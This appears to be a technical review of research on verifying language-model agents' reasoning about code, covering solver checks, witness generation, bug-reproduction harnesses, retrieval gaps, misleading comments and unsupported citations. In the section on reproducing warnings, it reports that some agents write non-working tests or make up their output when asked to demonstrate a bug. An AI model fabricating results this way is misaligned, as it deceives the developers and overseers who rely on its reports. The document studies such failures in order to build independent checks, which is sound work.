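In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate an agent's explanation of code into Datalog, a simple logic language. A Datalog program consists of facts, such as "line 2 sets `d` to a non-zero value", and rules for deriving new facts from old ones. A solver applies the rules until they produce no new facts, then checks whether the property in question is among the results.

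For the explanation to be right, two implications have to hold:

what the code does ⇒ the model's claims

the model's claims ⇒ the property

The solver checks only the second. Sistla and colleagues left the first to future work, suggesting that a compiler or a tool like CodeQL, which answers queries about source code, could supply the facts about what the code really does.

Their smallest example is a five-line program that should never pass anything but zero to a function called `output`.

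| Line | Code | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int a = 0;` | `defZero("a", 1)` |
| 2 | `int d = 2;` | `defNonZero("d", 2)` |
| 3 | `output(d);` | `outputFn("d", 3)` |
| 4 | `int c = a;` | `copy("c", "a", 4)` |
| 5 | `output(c);` | `outputFn("c", 5)` |

Under one pair of rules, a copy of a zero variable is zero and a copy of a non-zero variable is non-zero. Another rule classifies the program as unsafe if a line passes a variable to `output` after an earlier line gave it a non-zero value. The solver derives from the facts for lines 2 and 3 that the program is unsafe. Line 4 copies `a`, which is zero, into `c`, so the solver also derives that `c` is zero and line 5 does not make the program unsafe.

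If the model misread line 2 and wrote `defZero("d", 2)`, or left out the fact for line 2, the solver would apply the same rules correctly and find no violation. Only checking the first implication, by comparing the facts with the code, could expose either mistake.

The rules can also be wrong. If the program set `d` to 0 just before line 3, these rules would still classify it as unsafe, because any earlier non-zero value is enough for that classification.

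### Memory errors and equivalent programs

Sistla and colleagues first tried the method on 20 errors in which a program used memory that it had never set. A tool that watches running programs had already detected each error, so the agent only had to explain where the bad value came from. The solver confirmed an explanation if the facts included some x and y for which

uninitialized(x) and flow(x, y) and use(y)

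In other words, the program never set x, the value of x reached y, and the program used y.

Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each of 20 errors five times, and human reviewers accepted 88 of the 100 explanations. After one translation into Datalog, the solver confirmed only 18 of those 88, mostly because the translating model left out facts that the explanation contained. Repeating the translation five times and pooling the facts doubled the number to 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the errors. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as translator, the solver confirmed 27 explanations after a single translation.

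The solver confirmed none of the 12 wrong explanations. That is encouraging, but 12 is a small number, and pooling makes a false confirmation more likely. The condition above only requires certain facts to be present, so an extra fact can complete a proof but never break one. If one of the five attempts invented a flow from x to y, this condition would not reveal it, although Sistla and colleagues write that the formal checks will catch any inconsistencies the extra attempts introduce.

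They then had an agent decide whether the two pieces of code in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. A model translated both pieces into facts about where each value comes from and which conditions control it, and the solver tested whether the final values matched.

| Agent's verdict | Correct answer | Pairs | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | 6 | Equivalent for 3, different for 3 |
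| Equivalent | Different | 6 | Different for all 6 |
| Different | Equivalent | 2 | Different for both |
| Different | Different | 6 | Different for all 6 |

The agent was wrong about eight pairs, and the solver caught six of those mistakes. In one pair, the agent had called two loops equivalent, although they checked the conditions `str[i] != 0` and `i < len` in opposite orders. The loop that checks `str[i] != 0` first reads a character before confirming that `i` is in range, so the loops behave differently if they start beyond the end of the string. In the two cases that the solver missed, the agent hadn't fetched all the relevant code, such as the body of a function called `value`.

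Catching six of the eight mistakes is less impressive than it sounds, because the solver found only three of the 20 pairs equivalent, and a rule that always answered "different" would have caught the same six. That rule would also have rejected six correct verdicts, while the solver rejected three, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as a chain of `if` statements. The solver treats anything it cannot match as different, including functions with different names, which is how it caught a wrong verdict about a function called `has_value`. Sistla and colleagues had also picked 15 of the 20 pairs because their vocabulary of facts could fully describe that code.

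Repeating the translation helped here too. With a single attempt, seven of the pairs lacked necessary facts in at least one of three runs, so the result was inconclusive. With up to five attempts, the facts were complete every time.

### Are the claims true?

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran a small test of the first implication. They had a DeepSeek model predict the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, turned its claims into logical statements, and compared these with the programs. Of the 1,257 claims, 337 were about the program's structure, and none of those was wrong. The other 920 were about a particular run, such as how many times a loop repeats, and about ten of them were wrong. Several of the wrong claims came from traces that still reached the right output.

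Checking the first implication might add little for short, complete programs. These programs contained all the code the model needed, so this doesn't apply to a claim like "`find_backups` sorts by date".

The same model also audited 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Its claims about individual lines were again almost always right, and most of its errors were omissions or poor judgments. When Liu and Gao gave it a checklist of facts to work through, it judged 5 or 6 pairs correctly, down from 10, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list.

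*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a similar method for reasoning outside code. A model translates each step into first-order logic, and the Z3 solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. If a step needs support, the model supplies a premise. A language model can then judge whether the premise comes from the source text, but this judgment is not a formal proof.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, distinguishes recomputing a step from certifying an answer. In one example, a maths problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it was a solution but could not reveal that 0 was missing.

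### Building the missing code

Running a test can settle some claims without translating them into logic, but it requires a program that runs, and a model reporting a bug has often been given only one function.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, propose testing such a report by writing the missing code, which they call a completion. If the bug occurs when the completion runs, the completion and its input together are a witness, a concrete case in which the claimed behaviour happens.

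One example is an AI-written report about cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. According to the report, a call to `strcpy`, which copies text, could write past the end of a 40-byte buffer. But the code checks the length of the text just before the call. For the copy to overflow, the function that produces the text would have to return at least 40 characters with no end marker while reporting a length of, say, 20. Such a function would compile, but no sensible developer would write it.

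Whether the report is right thus depends on which completions count. Let M be the set of allowed completions. Then

- a claim that the code has a bug is true if the bug occurs in at least one completion in M;
- a claim that the code is safe is true only if no completion in M has the bug.

The cURL report is right if M contains everything that compiles, but wrong if M contains only functions that correctly report the length of their text and mark its end.

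In the backup example, an agent could write a `find_backups` that sorts by file name, and a test with one renamed backup would then show the code returning the wrong backups. The test wouldn't prove that the real project has the bug, but it would show what has to be true of `find_backups` for the bug to exist, and someone could then look that up.

Liu and colleagues built WitGen, a tool that has a coding agent write a completion it considers reasonable, compile it, and run it. An assertion, a memory-error detector, or another check outside the model then determines whether the bug occurred. If it didn't, the agent tries again, for up to three rounds. The results below are for GPT-5.4.

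| Claims | Number | Witness found | No witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities in published software | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Real faults in solutions to programming puzzles | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| False bug reports sent to cURL | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| False claims about puzzle solutions | 15 | 7 | 8 |

WitGen therefore produced a working demonstration for 11 of the 27 false claims. The code ran and the fault occurred, but only under conditions that the cURL developers or the puzzle's tests ruled out.

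One of these claims concerned a small cURL function, `storebuffer`, that writes a character into a buffer and moves to the next position. The witness allocated room for one character and called the function twice, but in cURL the calling code always makes sure there is room first. According to another report, a check on cookie expiry times could fail if the current time was large enough. WitGen could trigger that failure only by using a time type that the C standard allows but no modern system uses.

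When Liu and colleagues' prompt allowed any completion that compiled, WitGen found witnesses for 19 of the 27 false claims. When they added the missing condition to the prompt, such as "the caller has checked that there is room", it found none. But they knew why each claim was false when they wrote those conditions, and an evaluator would have to find the conditions in the repository.

Failing to find a witness doesn't refute a claim, since seven of the 23 claims without one were real vulnerabilities. The count of 43 successes may also be slightly too high, because a function with a real vulnerability can have an unrealistic witness too, and it's impossible to tell from the label alone which kind WitGen found.

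### Reproducing warnings in whole projects

With a whole project available, the agent can run the real code instead of inventing the missing parts, but it still shouldn't judge whether the run succeeded. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, found that agents asked to demonstrate a bug sometimes write a test that doesn't work or make up its output. In their system, one agent writes the demonstration and a separate agent reruns it and examines the result. Compared with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, AnyPoC produced 37% more valid demonstrations of real bugs and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports. It also helped find 121 new bugs in large projects such as Firefox and SQLite, and developers have confirmed 108 of them.

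He and colleagues leave the decision to fixed code. In a separate experiment, they let AGINT run programs, so that entries could reach its highest grade, "witnessed". They took warnings about 30 Java projects from two static analysers, SonarQube and Infer, which look for likely bugs without running the code. The warnings included 475 about null dereferences, where a program tries to use an object that isn't there, and 117 about resource leaks, where a program doesn't close something such as a file.

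For each warning, AGINT could submit up to 12 small programs meant to trigger the bug. The harness ran each one and applied a strict rule:

- For a null dereference, the program has to crash, and the flagged line has to be the last line of project code reached before the error. A crash that starts elsewhere doesn't count.
- For a leak, a file handle opened at the flagged line has to be still open when the program's main function returns.

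The baseline was a shell agent with the same model (GLM-5), budget and rules, but with a plain command line instead of the certificate.

| | AGINT | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|
| Null dereferences reproduced (of 475) | 293 (61.7%) | 253 (53.3%) |
| Leaks reproduced (of 117) | 62 (53.0%) | 58 (49.6%) |
| Program runs per warning | 15.9 | 24.5 |
| Cost per warning | $3.66 | $8.83 |

If those average costs hold for all 592 warnings, AGINT cost about $6 per reproduced bug and the shell agent about $17. The difference on null dereferences is about 2.6 times its standard error if the warnings are independent. Warnings from the same project probably aren't independent, however, and each agent ran only once. The difference on leaks could easily be chance.

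Nobody knows how many of the 592 warnings were real bugs, so these results can't show whether the harness ever confirms a false one. To test that, He and colleagues used 142 pairs of small programs from a collection called Juliet. Each pair has a faulty version and a corrected one, and the researchers removed any text that would show which was which. AGINT reproduced the fault in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the corrected ones. It submitted attempts for 138 of the corrected programs, and the harness rejected them all.

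There were no false confirmations in 142 cases, but the true rate for programs like these could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers also wrote some fake error reports by hand, and the crash rule on its own would have accepted two of them. No agent produced such a fake in the experiments, so the perfect score partly reflects how the agents behaved.

A reproduced crash also doesn't show that any user could cause it. As with `storebuffer`, the witness may pass null to a method that the rest of the project never calls with null. AGINT records whether the method is open to outside callers but doesn't require it to be.

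### Why a clean run leaves the question open

AGINT never declares a warning false. If it can't reproduce the bug within its budget, it reports only that it found no witness. This is because the two possible conclusions need different amounts of evidence:

- the bug exists: **some** run triggers the fault;
- the bug does not exist: **no** run triggers the fault.

One failing run proves the first statement, but a run without a failure rules out only the input it tried, and a program usually has far too many inputs to test them all. If one input in a thousand triggers a fault, an agent that tries 1,000 random inputs will still miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

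Agents don't choose test inputs at random, and this can make their tests more likely to miss a bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android driver. The driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the number to decide how far to write into an array of 16 items. The check lets negative numbers through, and the driver then cuts the 64-bit number down to 32 bits. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check, becomes 17, and makes the driver write past the end of the array. Testing every normal value from 0 to 16 would not reveal the bug.

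An evaluator can safely dismiss a warning only by using a method that covers all inputs. Li, Zhou and colleagues use Frama-C/Eva, an analyser that tracks the full range of values a variable could have. If it finds that no value in that range can cause the error, the warning can be dismissed. Analysing the entire Linux kernel this way is impractical, so in their system, EVIDENT, a language model writes a small C program that sets up and calls only the relevant code. The analyser, not the model, then determines whether the error is possible.

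The model can still hide a bug by accident. If its small program limits the driver's input to between 0 and 16, the analyser will correctly prove that this program is safe, although the real driver isn't. EVIDENT therefore requires the model to give every numeric input the full range of its type. EVIDENT also checks that nothing narrows the range before the driver's code starts, and that the analysis reaches the suspicious line without skipping part of the reported path.

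EVIDENT assessed 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. It dismissed 78 to 102 of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision itself, its overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 points higher, but it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

EVIDENT's proof applies to the small program the model wrote. Li, Zhou and colleagues say that their checks catch common ways the small program can lose a bug from the real driver, but don't prove that it keeps all of the driver's behavior. EVIDENT missed none of 40 bugs, which is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

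## When the retrieved evidence is missing, wrong or misread

An evaluator can pick the right claim to check and still reach the wrong verdict, in three fairly common ways. For example, an evaluator checking the false claim that `find_backups` sorts by date might search the repository but never open the file that defines that function. It might rely on a "newest first" comment that was true until somebody changed the code. Or it might read the line that sorts by file name and still conclude that the list is in date order because it expected it to be.

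### Evidence the search never reaches

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how well agents find the code they need to fix GitHub issues. Experienced developers identified this code for 1,136 issues by tracing what each accepted fix depended on, then removing anything the fix didn't need. The table shows how much of this code four models retrieved using ordinary shell commands on a subset of 500 issues.

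| Model | Necessary files found | Necessary lines found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% |

More elaborate search systems didn't solve the problem. With GPT-5 as the model, four of them found 61% to 73% of the files, and all four found fewer of the necessary lines than the shell commands did. Agents also retrieved code that they then failed to use in the final patch. The benchmark's measure of this was about 0.2 for GPT-5 and Claude, and over 0.4 for the other two models.

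Newer models miss files too. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) gave agents 287 tasks, such as finding the tests related to a change or the source file behind a test failure. GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the needed files in 35% of the tasks. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.4 opened none in 27% and GPT-5.5 in 29%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a simple claim. An evaluator checking what `find_backups` does can search for that name, whereas Qin and Xie removed the exact file paths from their queries. Their tasks are more like finding a restore command that implicitly relies on the order of the backups.

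Some agents seem to stop searching too early. In a small experiment with 45 tasks, Qin and Xie allowed GPT-5.5 up to 16 tool calls. It used an average of 3.7 and reached a needed file in 51% of the tasks. When they started it with randomly chosen irrelevant files, it averaged 8.5 calls and reached a needed file in 73%. However, its final selection of files barely improved, and they ran each setup only once per task. Agents that fill in certificates also sometimes stop tracing before they reach the decisive function.

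Using more than one kind of search helps because different methods miss different files. The best single method put an average of 70% of the needed files in its top 20 results across 345 tasks. But in all but 22 of the 287 tasks above, at least one method placed a needed file in its top 20. Once a search has found the right file, the evaluator still has to find the right part of it. The relevant passages had a median length of 27 lines, about 5% of the file.

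### What "no contradiction found" is worth

If an evaluator searches for evidence against a claim and finds none, the claim becomes more likely, but how much more depends on the search. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search. Let r be the chance that, if the claim is false, the evaluator finds the contradicting evidence and recognizes it. If the evaluator never mistakes something harmless for a contradiction, then

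P(true, given no contradiction found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Suppose p is 0.8. An empty search is reported as "no contradiction found" whatever the value of r, but it raises the probability to 0.93 if r = 0.7, raises it to only 0.85 if r = 0.3, and leaves it at 0.8 if r = 0.

The formula also shows why the evaluator should search for contrary evidence. A search for "newest first" will tend to turn up text that repeats the claim and could easily miss the line that refutes it. The evaluator would do better to look where a contradiction would appear if the claim were false. For `find_backups`, that means opening the definition, checking for a second definition with the same name, and looking for a test with a renamed backup. Reading the right definition brings r close to 1, apart from the chance of misreading it.

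An evaluator can't rely on a search tool's scores to determine that a repository lacks the answer. Qin and Xie tried treating a low top score as a sign that the answer was missing. A keyword method detected all 32 cases where they had deliberately paired a question with the wrong repository. With the same thresholds, it detected only 34% of 50 real issues whose cause lay outside the repository, for example in another library. When they set the thresholds using only real issues, another method detected 94% of the issues with outside causes, but it also rejected 62% of the questions the repository could answer.

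An evaluator that hasn't reached the decisive code should therefore report "not established" and list where it looked. This differs from reporting that the specification leaves a question open, because the definition of `find_backups` exists and would settle the claim. A person or another agent can use the list to continue the search.

### Documentation and comments that disagree with the code

A false comment doesn't stop a program from running, so nobody has to fix it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that comments can stop matching the code when developers change it without updating them, and that linked resources can decay. Major projects such as the Linux kernel also have this problem. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (2026) is about finding and repairing outdated function references in the kernel's comments.

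*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tested whether models notice such conflicts. The study planted faults in 456 Java methods, their documentation or both. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had to report any inconsistency and rank the sources by reliability. The prompt told them not to assume that either the code or the documentation was right.

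The models reported a conflict for 67% to 94% of the faulty documentation. Some also reported conflicts in 6% to 39% of the unchanged methods, where there were none. Ulfat and colleagues found that detection rates exceeded each model's false alarm rate by 55 to 77 percentage points for faulty documentation, but by only 14 to 43 points for faulty code.

This is odd, because the documentation and the code contradict each other in both cases. A model that compared them should do about equally well in both, unless the planted code faults were harder to see. The faulty-code case also most resembles the `find_backups` example, where a clear, plausible comment describes the order as "newest first" but the code does something else.

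Even when the models noticed a conflict, they didn't reliably distrust the right source. None of the seven consistently ranked faulty code as less reliable. Six of them stated about the same confidence whether they had caught a conflict or missed it, so an evaluator can't use low confidence to decide when to look again.

The evaluator should prefer source code to prose when checking a claim about what a program does now, since Python, for example, ignores comments when it runs code. If the claim is about what the developers promise or intend, the code may be the part that is wrong. Running the code can help show whether the code or the prose has been read correctly as a description of the program's behaviour. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a way to detect inconsistencies between code and documentation by generating tests automatically.

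Documentation can also be accurate but incomplete. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) tested generated documentation that was meant to describe a function's behaviour fully. Models predicted the function's output 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately from it than from documentation written by humans or by another tool.

A page can be right about one version of a library and wrong about the version in use. The private logging functions that Python 3.13 renamed are an example. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator can pin the version:

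1. Read the project's dependency files to find the exact version it installs.
2. Fetch the documentation for that version, or open the installed source code.
3. Record the version beside the verdict, so that an upgrade triggers a new check.

If the project allows a range of versions, the claim has to hold for all of them, or the verdict has to list the versions where it doesn't. Models relying on memory are not good at telling versions apart. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind*, leading models succeeded only 48% to 51% of the time on GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark that tests writing code for a particular library version.

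### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested models on code whose comments were sometimes missing or misleading. They collected 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves or moving fluids. For each program, they made a second version with a small defect, such as a reversed sign, that still ran but produced the wrong physics. They also made copies of both versions with no comments, with comments from a different kind of simulation, or with meaningless names such as `foobar1`.

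Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether each program's physics was right, first by reading it and then after up to six rounds of running code. Running code helped most where reading had been least accurate. Gemini 2.5 without thinking gained 9.3 points, while Gemini 3.7 on its high thinking setting gained only 1.9 because it was already 93% accurate from reading. Misleading comments badly hurt Gemini 2.5 without thinking, which accepted only 25% of the correct programs containing them, even after running code. They had little effect on Gemini 3.7.

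Whenever a model correctly rejected a faulty program, Berman and colleagues also had a stronger Gemini model compare the first model's explanation with the actual defect. For Gemini 2.5 with thinking, 21% of these explanations contained a false claim about the code, and 31% missed every real defect. For Gemini 3.7, 3% to 5% contained a false claim, and every explanation identified at least one real defect.

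In one case, Gemini 2.5 with thinking turned off ran a faulty fluid simulation, and the output stopped being valid numbers. The model correctly rejected the program, but the output didn't show which line was at fault, and the model misidentified it as the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was correct, and the error was a reversed sign elsewhere.

The 21% may be a little high. A human expert checked ten of Gemini 2.5's explanations and found false claims in four, while the Gemini judge had found them in six. The results also combine programs with good, missing and misleading comments, so bad comments may not have caused the bad explanations. Even so, the results show that an evaluator can't assume a model found the error just because its verdict is right.

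Gemini 3.7 made a different mistake on a wave simulation that contained an extra force. It ran a numerical check, found that the saved values matched what it expected, and accepted the program. But the check only tested behaviour that the faulty program had produced. Comments, tests and logs written by the party under review need confirmation from an independent source.

### Evidence the model reads but doesn't follow

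Sistla and colleagues asked an agent built on Gemini models from 2024 and early 2025 whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent. The two differed only in a condition, where one called `session_input.has_value()` and the other `IsEmpty(session_input)`. The agent answered that they were equivalent because, by common C++ conventions, something has a value exactly when it isn't empty.

That depends on how the project defines the two functions. For example, a variable that may or may not hold a list can hold an empty one. The variable then has a value, but a function that checks the list's contents would still report it as empty. Sistla and colleagues gave the agent both definitions, and it still reasoned incorrectly about the two programs. Better retrieval could not have helped, because the agent already had the evidence.

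The models are old, and a current one may well get this case right, but newer experiments have found the same tendency in models used as judges. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had models grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The judges' instructions still required them to accept answers that matched the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that plainly agreed with the reference.

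When Lee and colleagues chose wrong references that matched a judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the procedure, but they did worse when the reference conflicted with their own answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Stronger reasoning models did much better, and GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set.

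In that experiment the judge remembered the facts correctly and the reference was wrong, so some resistance to the reference is understandable. But a private helper's source code is right by definition, and what the model seems to remember about it is only a guess based on similar names.

Models can also rely too much on the text they are given. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models with passages that agreed or conflicted with their existing knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible conflicting passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, while an implausible one cut it only to 71.8%. When it had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible conflicting passage than with one that agreed.

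Earlier studies disagreed about whether models follow their memory or the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the quality of the evidence. Models answered from memory 47% of the time in a study that swapped names in existing passages. In another study, which used fluently written counter-evidence, they followed the text 96% of the time.

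Simply telling a judge to trust the retrieved text is risky. Sun and colleagues found that asking for a rationale or repeating the passage made models rely on the passage more, which helped when it was the right source and hurt when it wasn't. An evaluator should confirm that the text describes the right version before telling the judge to follow it over its own memory.

Library behaviour may be an especially hard case. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least persuasive about facts that change over time, although its experiments used general questions, not code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports a similar problem across 270 real changes to Python libraries. Among the programs that tried to use a changed function, 42.6% ran when the model had only a short note about the change, and 66.4% ran when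 it had the full documentation.

Changes to existing functions were harder for the models than new functions or replacements. Even with the documentation, only 58% of the programs involving such changes ran, possibly because the old and new calls look alike. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall share of programs that ran from 66.4% to about 74%, mostly because of the final check. The models were older and mostly small, so the gain from checking is more informative than the rates.

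A judge could make a similar check by answering a question before it sees the claim. If the judge sees only the source of `find_backups` and is asked "What does this function sort by?", it should be less likely to answer "date" than if it were asked to confirm that the list is in date order.

The judge could run `has_value` and `IsEmpty` on a variable that holds an empty list. If both return true, the two conditions are not equivalent, whatever the usual convention is.

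### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can be real and relevant without supporting the sentence it is attached to, so asking for one doesn't always expose a misreading. Most measurements of this come from research agents, which search the web and write reports with sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The paper also reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented.

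A program can easily check that a link works or that a cited line of code exists, as AGINT's harness does. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can give readers false confidence, because the pages may not support the claims that cite them.

One cause of unsupported claims is that the model sees too little of each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model wrote reports from source excerpts. When it had the right sources, they supported 37% of its cited claims with short excerpts and 58% with longer ones. When it retrieved its own sources, longer excerpts raised the figure from 45% to 58% but didn't help it cite more of the necessary sources.

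An evaluator can have a second judge compare each claim with the cited passage, without seeing the first judge's explanation. The passage has to be long enough to include anything that might contradict the claim. If it includes only the name `find_backups` and the comment "newest first", the second judge will probably agree that the function sorts by date. The judge needs the whole function, including the line that sorts by file name.
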